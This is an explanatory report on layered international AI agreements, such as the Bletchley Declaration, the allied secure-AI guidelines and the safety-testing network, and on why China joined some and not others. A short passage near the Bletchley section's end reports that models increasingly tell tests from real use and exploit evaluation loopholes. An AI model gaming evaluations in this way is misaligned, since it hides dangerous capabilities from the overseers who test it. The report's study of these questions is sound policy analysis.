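# Layers of International AI Agreement and the Inclusion of Strategic Rivals

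## Why AI agreements come in layers, and what joining one costs

Since 2023, governments have made many international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI). Few are treaties; the main exception is the Council of Europe's 2024 convention. Most are declarations, which are joint political texts that are not legally binding. Others are technical guidelines, networks of government laboratories, or ongoing talks between two governments. The agreements overlap in subject but differ in how much they require, and no single body oversees them. Each one is a layer, and a state can belong to some layers but not others.

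China is the clearest case. In November 2023 it signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the risks of advanced AI from a summit in Britain, but no Chinese agency signed the guidelines on building AI systems securely that British, American and other allied cyber agencies published the same month. China also does not belong to the international network of safety institutes, government-backed bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. All three deal with the risks of powerful AI and how governments should respond, so the subject alone cannot explain why China joined only the first.

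The breadth of an agreement is how many states belong to it, and which ones. Its depth is how much it makes them act differently than they would have without it. A minilateral group, such as the network of institutes, is a small set of states that come together because of shared interests or capabilities, rather than a body open to all. A strategic rival is a state that another state treats as its main military and technological competitor, as the United States and China regard each other.

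A state can be missing from an agreement because the organisers did not invite it (exclusion) or because they did and it did not sign (refusal). A list of signatories looks the same either way. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2024) describes a case of refusal. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. The United States rejoined the agency in July 2023 but had still not adopted the text by March 2024, although nobody was preventing it from doing so.

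### What a state weighs

One can write a government's choice as a short inequality. It joins a layer when

**S + V + K > C + E + P**

On the left, S is the standing that membership brings, V (for voice) is influence over the text, and K is access to what the other members know. On the right, C is the constraints the state accepts, E is exposure, meaning what the state reveals about its capabilities and weaknesses by taking part or being checked, and P is the political cost at home. Each term counts only the difference that joining makes. If the members publish their test results, K is close to zero because outsiders can read them too.

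These terms have no common unit, and no foreign ministry adds them up. The inequality is still useful because the terms change together as an agreement becomes more demanding. Under a declaration, C and E are near zero, so a little standing is enough to attract almost any state. Joint testing of models raises K a good deal and also raises E. Whether a state's net benefit rises or falls between a declaration and joint testing depends on who the other members are, because revealing a weakness to an ally does less harm than revealing it to a rival.

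The organisers face a similar choice about whom to invite. Inviting a state adds reach and legitimacy, and it may bring in the very government whose conduct worries everyone else. But the newcomer may insist on a weaker text, and it will learn things about the members. A state joins only if both it and the organisers decide in favour. A refusal reveals something about the state that refused, whereas an exclusion reveals only what the organisers thought, since the uninvited state never had to decide. Organisers may also leave a state out because they expect it to refuse, so some recorded exclusions may be closer to refusals.

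### Breadth against depth

A treaty that no state breaks may be one that required nothing difficult. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made this argument in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They were responding to many treaty scholars of the mid-1990s, who had concluded that states mostly keep their international commitments without much threat of punishment. The paper compares this conclusion to that of a school board member who attends concerts in a district that has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, hears few wrong notes, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. The orchestras may have switched to easier pieces, and states can similarly choose treaties that are easy to keep.

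They therefore measure a treaty's depth as the gap between what it requires and what its members would have done anyway. By that measure, some famous agreements are shallow. The 1972 interim agreement of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish the ones it had already started.

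Deep agreements are rarer because they are harder to enforce. Downs and colleagues give an example in which two states start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them. As the cut gets deeper, the one-off gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from keeping the agreement, so the threatened retaliation has to last longer. Two periods of retaliation are enough to deter cheating on a 5 percent cut, but even endless retaliation cannot deter it on a cut much beyond 37 percent.

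If some states will face strong pressure to defect, perhaps from industries that want protection in a recession, the others can leave them out and then set and enforce a higher standard. This could explain why deep agreements tend to be small and large ones shallow. The Mediterranean Plan against marine pollution, for example, was large and shallow. Its negotiators reached consensus by removing any meaningful limit on dumping, and pollution went up. The article is a standard source for the trade-off between breadth and depth, but it is more tentative than its reputation suggests. On whether the trade-off is real, it says "We do not know."

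They made a stronger version of the argument in a 1998 paper, which Gilligan (2004) criticizes in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* He first shows where the trade-off comes from. Suppose eleven states each want to allow a different amount of pollution, and the members of an agreement vote on one limit for everybody. A majority vote selects the limit that the middle member prefers. If all eleven states join, that member is the sixth-cleanest state. If only the five cleanest join, it is the third-cleanest, and the limit is much stricter. Excluding the laggards therefore produces a stricter limit, but only because all members have to live under the same one.

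The result does not hold without that condition. In Gilligan's example, three states share a body of water. Two want it clean and the third does not much care. If the third joins under a lax limit that is still lower than what it pollutes now, the other two have no reason to pollute more, and they may even do better than before. In one of his numerical cases, four states would each emit 1 unit without a treaty and a fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among all five brings the total down to about 2.2, while a treaty without the fifth brings it to about 3.5. Part of the difference comes from the four, who together emit about 0.8 under the larger treaty and 1.5 under the smaller one, because they give up more when the big polluter gives up something in return.

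In this model, the state that proposes the treaty offers every other state just enough to make accepting no worse than refusing, or slightly more if that state would otherwise cheat. The joining inequality just holds when accepting is no worse than refusing, and organisers can change whether joining is worthwhile by changing the offer.

Gilligan's argument for inclusion carries over only partly to AI. He assumes that no treaty takes effect until every invited state accepts it, so an invited state can't stay out and benefit from the others' restraint. In his example, the fifth state would prefer to be left out. Summit hosts have no such rule and publish the text with whichever governments sign. Gilligan also accepts that the trade-off is real where members must adopt a single policy, as in Europe's monetary union. A summit declaration is a single policy in this sense because everyone signs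 the same words, which tend to move towards what the most reluctant signatory will accept. A common method for testing models would also be a single policy. Gilligan's argument would be stronger for a text that put separate duties on the few states with companies building frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

Later research has mostly complicated the supposed trade-off between depth and participation. In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) call the dilemma too simple, because depth has several dimensions and an agreement can be demanding on one and lax on another. For trade, Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that the trade-off arises when a group of states makes its first deal, and they expect it to be absent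 from follow-up agreements.

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, apply the older view to AI. They expect the deepest cooperation among like-minded economic and security allies, and narrower common ground wherever membership is wider. They base this on observed behaviour rather than a test. The United States and China backed each other's AI resolutions at the UN General Assembly, but their direct cooperation stayed tentative. They make an important exception for limits on military AI, where they think no broader consensus is possible until the United States and China agree, so the small group that has to agree first is the two rivals.

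### Transparency against security

Deeper agreements make constraints more burdensome, and joining one can also expose a state to its rivals. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that arms control deals are scarce because inspections reveal too much. They observe that arms races are expensive for both sides, that a deal to stop would leave both better off, and that inspections should be able to deal with cheating. But an inspector who visits a military base to confirm that it holds no banned weapons may also learn how best to attack it.

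In their model, how closely one side monitors the other sets the chance, τ, of catching a violation. The monitoring side needs τ to be above some minimum, or it will not believe that the other is complying. The minimum is higher if the other side could arm quickly and would gain a lot by it. The monitored side needs τ to stay below some maximum. Above that, its opponent would do better to use what it has learned, by attacking or by building up its own forces, than to keep the deal. If the minimum is above the maximum, no level of monitoring satisfies both sides and there is no deal. If monitoring did not create this security risk, a deal would always be available in the model, however tempting it was to cheat, because the monitored side could open up further without harm.

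In their starkest example, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction made Iraq look guilty. Between the world wars, Britain resisted arms inspections because it feared exposing how weak its armaments were, while France would not accept limits without inspections because it could not otherwise be sure Germany was complying. The one real success of those years was in limiting large warships, which states could count through ordinary espionage.

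With the Cold War added, the arms races Coe and Vaynman examine account for almost 40 percent of all military spending in the past two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races in which the problem arose, not how much arming the problem caused, and documents from those negotiations also show other obstacles.

The trade-off is more severe for capabilities that are smaller, faster to produce, and more like civilian technology, because checking them requires more intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman contrast warships with cyber weapons, and AI is closer to cyber weapons because the same chips and the same kind of model can serve a hospital or an air force. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) examines the resulting dilemma for states that want to curb a military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses of the same technology.

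Most AI agreements so far set no limits that anyone would need to verify, so the arms control model fits them only loosely. But they can still expose sensitive information. A government that lets foreign testers probe its companies' best models shows them where the safeguards fail. A laboratory that shares its method for measuring how well a model finds software flaws reveals what it fears and how far along it is. Among allies this is tolerable and often the point. If a rival took part, both sides would have reason to hold back, which could by itself explain why China is party to the declaration but not the testing network. Distrust would also explain it, as would domestic politics.

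Domestic politics can also make agreement easier. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty about a country's direction, after a change of leader or during unrest, sometimes makes arms control between adversaries possible. States that had relied on informal understandings hedge by putting them in writing, with light monitoring. States that had expected to be deceived take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. So the cost side of the inequality may look fixed for years and then shift within months.

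### Overlapping institutions with no hierarchy

China is in one AI agreement and out of another because different organisers made separate choices about separate texts. Political scientists call the resulting arrangement a "regime complex". *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004) uses the term for a set of partially overlapping regimes with no hierarchy among them, where a regime is the rules and institutions that govern one subject.

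The best-known account, Keohane and Victor's *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011), describes a regime complex as an arrangement between a single integrated treaty system and complete fragmentation. In climate policy it includes the UN's framework convention, clubs such as the G20, the World Bank's funds, an expert panel that assesses the science, and deals between pairs of countries. Their 2010 working paper of the same title explains that this arrangement came about because the problems vary too much for one institution, a comprehensive bargain demands more concessions than many states think it is worth, and governments that have already invested in one body resist merging it into another.

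Keohane and Victor think a good regime complex can work better than any politically feasible comprehensive regime, mainly because it adapts more easily. But in the working paper they rate the existing climate complex low on all six of their criteria, including coherence and accountability, and warn that scattered institutions can multiply vetoes and end in gridlock. In the 2011 article they see little reason to expect emissions cuts fast enough to stop warming at two degrees.

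The Carnegie paper applied the idea to AI in March 2024. A year earlier, the founders of OpenAI had proposed a body for superintelligence like the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog. According to the paper, the search for a single institution had already faded, and a collection of bodies would replace it. Their membership would vary by subject, with every state included where everyone's consent matters and only a few where others lack the skills or shared aims. Kerry and colleagues like this arrangement because if one forum fails, others can carry on.

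The drawback of having several layers is that a government that dislikes one body can turn to another or found its own. Scholars call this forum shopping, and Carnegie considers it particularly common between adversaries such as the United States and China. It warns of what happened in cyberspace, a field that discord among the major powers has badly fragmented. For the same reason, it called Britain's decision to include China in the 2023 summit prudent.

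Having several layers of agreement on one subject also changes the joining inequality for each layer. A state loses less standing by refusing a text if it can point to another forum where it takes part. Organisers lose less by leaving a rival out of a narrow group if the rival has a seat in a broad one. A broad declaration can therefore be a first step towards deeper cooperation with a rival, or it can make it comfortable to go no further.

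The main cases are seven sets of AI agreements and one older nuclear group. States can endorse a declaration long after the meeting that produced it, so the numbers are accurate only for the dates or stages given.

| Case | Year | Form | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 2023 | Declaration | 28 states and the EU |
| Secure AI development guidelines | 2023 | Non-binding technical guidance | Agencies from 18 states |
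| Network of AI safety institutes | 2024 | Working network of testing bodies | 9 states and the EU at launch |
| Military AI declarations | 2023–2026 | Several separate declarations | From about 35 to about 60 states, depending on the text |
| Paris and New Delhi summits; UN dialogue | 2025–2026 | Two declarations and a UN forum | About 60 signatories in Paris, over 80 in New Delhi; all 193 UN members in the dialogue |
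| Pax Silica; World AI Cooperation Organization | 2025 onwards | US-led supply-chain group; organisation proposed by China | Under ten states at Pax Silica's first signing; China's proposal addressed to all states |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | 2026 | Bilateral talks | 2 |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | Non-binding export guidelines | 7 at the start, including the Soviet Union |

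## Bletchley Park, 2023: a declaration with China, a testing agreement without it

Britain held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, 28 countries, including China, and the European Union agreed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. On the second day, ten countries and the EU, without China, agreed a plan with ten companies for testing new models. The host and the subject were the same on both days, so China's absence from the second agreement was probably due to its terms or to how Britain arranged the meeting.

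### The dispute over the invitation

Relations with Beijing were already strained when Britain sent the invitation. AJ Bell's *China invited to Rishi Sunak's AI summit despite Westminster spy row* reports that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak argued that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage every leading AI power, but a week before the summit he still could not say for certain that China would come. Jonathan Berry, the minister for AI, said the summit was about safety and that Britain would not want to share technical advances "with anybody but our allies", according to City AM's *UK minister: Include China in AI summit for 'safety of species'*.

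Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote to him asking him to reconsider. According to The Independent, she argued that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a summit. Iain Duncan Smith, a former leader of their party, said the government's stance on China "smells of appeasement". Other members of Parliament asked whether a state that the West sees as a military threat belonged in meetings about sensitive technology. These worries about cheating and exposure are stronger objections to a joint testing scheme than to a declaration, which commits governments to little and reveals little sensitive information.

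Japan, the United States and the EU also resisted inviting China, according to Sumability's *China expected at UK AI summit despite pushback from allies*, a short summary of a news report. It says Britain was considering admitting China to policy discussions while keeping it out of the central diplomatic events. A second-hand summary is weak evidence of what allies said in private, but the arrangement it describes is close to what happened in November.

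Researchers had suggested something similar. *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, reported on a discussion among experts who disagreed about whether China should attend. If Chinese officials attended, other states might lose enthusiasm and some topics would be harder to discuss freely. Smaller side meetings would partly solve these problems.

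China's public case for taking part was about equal standing. In September the state-owned China Daily had published *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023). Wu Zhaohui, the vice-minister of science and technology who led the delegation, told the opening session that countries have equal rights to develop and use AI whatever their size. Two weeks earlier President Xi Jinping had launched a Global AI Governance Initiative built on the same principle, which also opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI. These statements don't explain why Beijing chose to attend this particular summit, but they are consistent with a government that wanted standing and a say in the declaration's text, and had to give up very little to get them.

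### What the declaration commits governments to

In the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the governments at Bletchley accepted that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They attributed the danger to deliberate misuse and to "unintended issues of control", meaning systems that do not do what their makers intend. They singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and added that frontier models may make disinformation worse. They were concerned partly because nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes the risks hard to predict.

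Under the declaration, governments, international bodies, companies, universities and civil society all share responsibility. Developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, which includes testing them. But the governments only "encourage" developers to be open about how they plan to measure and limit dangerous capabilities.

Governments committed themselves to even less. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop their own policies in response, support an "internationally inclusive" research network, and meet again in 2024. The text sets no deadline for any policy and no standard that a model must meet, and it appoints no one to check compliance. By the measure Downs and colleagues use for treaties, these commitments are very shallow.

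The declaration might have been just as weak without China. It allows national approaches to differ according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", a phrase that suits Beijing, but it also asks governments to consider a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation, which was the British government's own slogan that year. Neither London nor Washington wanted other states writing its AI rules. China's presence added its agreement, alongside the United States, that AI could cause catastrophic harm, including through loss of control.

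The published list matches the usual count of 28 countries and the EU, although it is headed as a list of countries represented, not signatories. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024, making 29. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page on the report's advisory panel refers to 30 nations that Britain invited to the summit, and the panel's members come from those 30. New Zealand and Mexico are among the 30 but not among the countries represented. Britain invited both, so it did not exclude them, but their absence alone does not show that they refused. Russia is on neither list, so Britain did exclude it.

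### The testing plan

Sunak chaired the main sessions on the second day. The National (2023) reported beforehand that a small group of governments and the UN would discuss priorities for the next five years, and that leading AI companies would join a second session. The result was a chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). It names Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. It also names Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI, none of which is Chinese.

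Those governments and companies agreed to collaborate on testing the next generation of models for national security, safety and societal risks, both before and after release. Each government accepted a growing role in having outsiders test the models developed in its country. The governments also planned to work towards common methods, exchange staff, and share results with other countries where a model would be in use, if they could do so safely.

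This is more than the declaration asked for, but it is not binding. Companies accepted that they share responsibility for testing, but none promised to hand over a particular model or to hold one back if it did badly. The statement also limits whom governments are to work with to those that have "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". China plainly had the capabilities, so this rule could exclude it only on the grounds of interests.

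Part of the plan would not have required rivals to trust each other. A government can arrange tests of its own companies' models without showing anyone the results, and China could have accepted that duty on the same terms as the United States. Sharing methods and results, however, would expose information to rivals. Britain put both parts into one text, so a country could not agree to the testing without also agreeing to the sharing.

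### Was China invited?

The list of names cannot settle this, because the UN is also missing from the testing statement even though its Secretary-General, António Guterres, joined the leaders that day.

Reuters reported that the second day's talks did not include Chinese representatives, and the South African broadcaster eNCA reported that Britain had not invited them to the more sensitive sessions. The next day, China's science ministry said Wu had attended a ministerial meeting on the second day, although Britain had not listed him and he was missing from the handshakes and the group photograph. Reuters published this account as *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting Even Though UK Did Not Acknowledge*. Asked why, the ministry told reporters to contact the British organisers. It would not explain why China had not agreed to the testing plan, and a British spokesperson would not discuss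 individual countries.

Both accounts may be right, because Wu could have attended a different roundtable from the one on testing. British ministers ran at least three others that day, and the summaries of them in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) do not list who came. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post supports this reading, reporting that Chinese officials attended both days but that Britain did not invite them to a public meeting on the safety and security risks.

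The strongest evidence that China was excluded is a remark by Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, on the first day. Some sessions were for "like-minded countries", he told Bloomberg TV, "so it might not be appropriate for China to join". He said this before the testing session, which makes it unlikely that China refused the text during it. Reuters reported speculation that China had not backed the agreement, and that protocol might explain the photograph because Wu was junior to the other participants. In none of these accounts did China see a draft and turn it down. China was therefore probably excluded from the testing plan, but British officials did not confirm this at the time.

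Sunak avoided the question at his closing news conference. He said that some people had told him not to invite China and others that he would never get an agreement with it, and that "both were wrong."

### What each group produced in the next year

The broad group produced a scientific report. The governments at Bletchley agreed to support an international review of the evidence on frontier AI, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Each country Britain had invited could nominate someone to an advisory panel. An interim version was ready in May 2024 for the next summit, in Seoul. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) lists Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as China's nominee.

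The first full edition followed in January 2025. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) credits 96 experts and a panel with nominees from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. Yi Zeng was still on the panel, as was Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce. Two scientists from Tsinghua University in Beijing were senior advisers, and the Chinese company Zhipu was among the firms that reviewed the report.

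Taking part required almost nothing of China or the other participants. The panel only advised, and independent writers had full discretion over the content. They recommended no policies, and the report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of any government. It drew on existing research, so no state had to reveal what it knew. The report still gave governments that distrust each other a common account of the evidence, including on loss of control. It is hard to name a decision in Washington or Beijing that it changed.

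The smaller group, which excluded China, went on to test models. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit, and the international network of such institutes grew from there. In April 2024 Britain and the United States signed an agreement to work together on testing. In August the American institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. In November the British and American institutes published the results of their joint pre-release test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

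Government testers had examined a commercial model before the public could use it, which was closer to a change in behaviour than anything the declaration led to. The testing was voluntary, however, and the American agreements covered two of the ten companies. Bletchley also doesn't deserve all the credit, because the United States was already moving in this direction. Two days before the summit opened, President Biden had signed an order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the US government.

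### The report in 2026

The second and latest full edition appeared in February 2026. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) name 29 countries on the panel, still including China but no longer the United States, the only one of the previous 30 to have gone. The United States seems to have left late. The British government's panel list of July 2025 still had an American nominee, a lawyer from the Department of Commerce, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) still counted 30 countries in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an interim update that November.

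Bengio said that the United States commented on earlier drafts and then declined to sign the final version. The Department of Commerce did not respond to a question about the decision, so the reason is unknown. The content is unlikely to have been a heavy burden, since the new edition also makes no specific policy recommendations and the panel endorses none. The remaining explanations under the joining inequality are that signing would have hurt the government politically at home, or that it judged that a seat on the panel no longer brought much standing.

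American researchers and companies stayed involved after their government left. Academics at Stanford, MIT and Princeton helped write the 2026 edition, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are among its industry reviewers. The Chinese government's nominee and the two advisers from Tsinghua remain, but the list of reviewers no longer includes a Chinese company, as it did a year earlier with Zhipu.

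The plan that China never joined calls for testing models before release. Bengio and colleagues also report in the new edition that such testing has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected until after release, even in countries whose governments do test.

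## The secure AI development guidelines and allied cyber agencies

On 26 November 2023, less than four weeks after the Bletchley summit, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the Guidelines for Secure AI System Development. The two agencies led the work, and 21 other agencies and ministries, none of them Chinese, endorsed it. The Guidelines are voluntary technical advice to companies, and they cover only how to stop attackers from stealing, corrupting or misusing an AI system.

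The agencies arranged their advice by the four stages of an AI system's life, as presented in Digital Watch's *US-UK Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023). At the design stage, developers should model threats by working out how someone might attack the system and how a failure in part of it would affect users and society. During development, they should check their suppliers' security and, for critical systems, have an alternative ready in case a supplier falls short. At deployment, they should protect the model itself, including from outsiders who could reproduce its behavior from its answers to enough queries, without breaking in. Once the system is in operation, they should log its inputs, within the limits of privacy law, so that they can investigate misuse.

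SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023) calls the Guidelines a curious collection of common-sense suggestions. They are shallow, because a careful company would have done most of what they recommend anyway.

### Who signed

CISA (2023) counted 23 organisations behind the Guidelines. They come from 18 countries, 13 of which had also been at Bletchley.

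| Country | Endorsing bodies | At Bletchley |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Australian Cyber Security Centre | Yes |
| Canada | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Yes |
| Chile | Government incident response team | Yes |
| Czechia | National Cyber and Information Security Agency | No |
| Estonia | Information System Authority; National Cyber Security Centre | No |
| France | National cybersecurity agency (ANSSI) | Yes |
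| Germany | Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) | Yes |
| Israel | National Cyber Directorate | Yes |
| Italy | National Cybersecurity Agency | Yes |
| Japan | National cybersecurity centre (NISC); Cabinet Office science secretariat | Yes |
| New Zealand | National Cyber Security Centre | No |
| Nigeria | National Information Technology Development Agency | Yes |
| Norway | National Cyber Security Centre | No |
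| Poland | Ministry of Digital Affairs; NASK research institute | No |
| Singapore | Cyber Security Agency | Yes |
| South Korea | National Intelligence Service | Yes |
| United Kingdom | NCSC | Yes |
| United States | CISA; National Security Agency (NSA); FBI | Yes |

Fifteen of the 28 countries at Bletchley are missing from the list: Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Ireland, Kenya, the Netherlands, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. The Netherlands, Spain and Türkiye are NATO allies of Britain and the United States, so absence from the list is not by itself a sign of rivalry.

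The US government described the Guidelines as the first of their kind that countries had agreed to globally, and Security Magazine's *DHS CISA release joint guidelines for secure AI system development* repeats that description. Every member of the G7 signed, but "globally" overstates the agreement's reach because China, India, Brazil and Indonesia did not. American companies contributed more to the text than most governments did. According to Journal of Cyber Policy's *UK’s NCSC Publishes “The Guidelines for Secure AI System Development”*, Google, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft all contributed.

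### Fewer signers for the later guidance

Much of the group also joined the next joint document, Engaging with Artificial Intelligence, which Australia led in January 2024. It advises organisations that use AI but do not build it. Agencies from ten other countries joined. They came from Australia's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) and from Germany, Israel, Japan, Norway, Singapore and Sweden.

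Later guidance had fewer signatories. In April 2024 the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, led Deploying AI Systems Securely, which only Five Eyes agencies signed. It covers matters such as using digital signatures to check that nobody has altered a model since its maker released it. In May 2025 the NSA led AI Data Security, on protecting training data from tampering. Only the Five Eyes countries other than Canada signed it. In December 2025 Germany and the Netherlands joined all of the Five Eyes in principles for using AI in the control systems of power stations, waterworks and factories.

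In June 2026 the Five Eyes alone warned of attacks that use AI and urged organisations to strengthen their defences before an incident becomes a financial and operational crisis (Nichols, 2026, *Five Eyes alliance warns of potential AI-powered cyber threat “crises”*).

The number of countries went from 18 to 11, then to five, four, seven and back to five, an uneven drift towards the Five Eyes. The most likely reason is convenience. The Five Eyes agencies already share classified information and write cyber warnings together every year, and a text with five signers needs fewer rounds of approval than one with 18. A trade-off between breadth and depth does not explain the drift as well, because the later documents ask for more technical detail but are just as voluntary as the first.

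### Why no Chinese agency signed

Unlike at Bletchley, there was no public dispute about whether to invite China. Accounts of the drafting name the partners but not anyone else Britain and the United States may have approached. It is therefore more likely that China was excluded, but this is an inference.

One possible reason is who the signers are. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, according to the NCSC's website, and the NSA co-published the Guidelines (NSA, 2023). In six of the 18 countries (the Five Eyes and South Korea), an intelligence service or a branch of one signed. But signers did not have to be intelligence bodies, since Nigeria's IT development agency and a Polish research institute also signed, so a civilian Chinese body could have fitted the format.

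A stronger reason is that these agencies spend much of their time defending against China. In May 2023, six months before the Guidelines came out, agencies from all the Five Eyes countries accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of infiltrating American critical infrastructure. In August 2026 the American agencies' *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026) described a China-linked group's attacks on military and infrastructure targets. By November the NCSC was calling China the "most sophisticated and sustained" cyber challenge facing Britain. *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports the foreign ministry's reply that Britain had long politicised cybersecurity and that countries should write new rules on AI and cyber risk together under the United Nations.

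The distrust is mutual. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, cited Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

The same month, on 8 September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The Guidelines had warned about this practice in 2023. CyberScoop lists the six as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that the companies had been doing this since 2024, over millions of exchanges with American models, and that it was the core of their AI development strategy. Z.AI, formerly Zhipu,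 had reviewed the 2025 International AI Safety Report.

China's foreign ministry dismissed the charges, according to *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026). The advisory is good evidence of how American agencies see Chinese AI companies, but weaker evidence of hacking, because a company can distil a model without breaking into anything. The NSA's notice lists three US agencies and no ally, although a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai points out that the State Department had told its diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments. No public evidence shows whether allies declined to sign or were never asked.

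Letting China sign the Guidelines would still not have been dangerous. In the joining inequality, access and exposure were both close to zero, because the text is public and signing it reveals nothing about a country's systems. China would have gained a little standing and some influence over the wording, but its signature would have caused political trouble at home for a Chinese agency endorsing advice from the NSA and for British ministers who had only just faced complaints about the Bletchley invitation. The fear of revealing weaknesses to a rival, central to Coe and Vaynman's account of arms control, explains why China has no place in the meetings where these agencies trade classified warnings. It explains China's absence from the public Guidelines only indirectly, because the people in those meetings also wrote the Guidelines.

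### China's own framework

A Chinese developer could follow the Guidelines without anyone's permission, and would find much of the same advice in China's own guidance. In September 2024 China's national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, published an AI Safety Governance Framework in Chinese and English. A second version followed in September 2025.

| Point | Guidelines (2023) | China's framework (2024, revised 2025) |
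|---|---|---|
| Force | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Subject | Security of AI systems | Security, plus content, ethics and social effects |
| Life cycle | Design, development, deployment, operation | Secure development standards for design, research and development, deployment and maintenance |
| Suppliers | Vet them and keep an alternative | Track and repair flaws in software and hardware; foreign export restrictions count as a risk |
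| Copying of models | Guard against theft and against reconstruction through queries | Theft of a model's parameters and structure counts as a risk |
| Sharing information | Developers join groups that share lessons | Developers and providers report threats; countries cooperate in emergencies |
| Loss of control | Outside the subject | A future risk in 2024, with more weight in 2025 |

The two texts treat the security of the system itself similarly and use nearly the same four stages. They disagree most clearly on supply chains. The Guidelines warn of careless or compromised suppliers, while TC260 also warns that a foreign government could cut off chips and software, an obvious reference to American export controls.

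The Chinese framework is also much broader. TC260 includes the risk that AI spreads harmful content or disturbs the social order, which Western cyber agencies would not cover in a security manual. It also includes the risk that AI systems one day escape human control, which the Guidelines leave out. On loss of control, China's framework is closer to the Bletchley Declaration than the allied agencies' guidance is.

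Disagreement over security practice therefore probably did not keep China out. A text limited to the advice both sides shared might have been possible, but it would have added little in practice, since companies on each side already had that advice.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Membership matters far more when the information is secret. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards, newer cryptographic methods that the US standards agency, NIST, chose to withstand quantum computers. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

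The companies told the US government first, and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Britain was the next government known to have been informed. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists on 3 December that the agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). It is not public whether the other Five Eyes members, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, got the same briefing. At least one company, Cloudflare, knew before most governments did. Its chief executive said that the company, which carries and protects a large share of web traffic, had received a briefing.

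Everyone else learned of the discoveries on 2 December, when the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to move to post-quantum methods immediately. Three US agencies said jointly that there was no immediate and widespread threat, and eight technology companies endorsed the advice within hours. The American documents did not identify the algorithms or the companies that had made the discoveries, according to YAC News' *NSA tells national security system operators to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately* (2026). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves as the companies.

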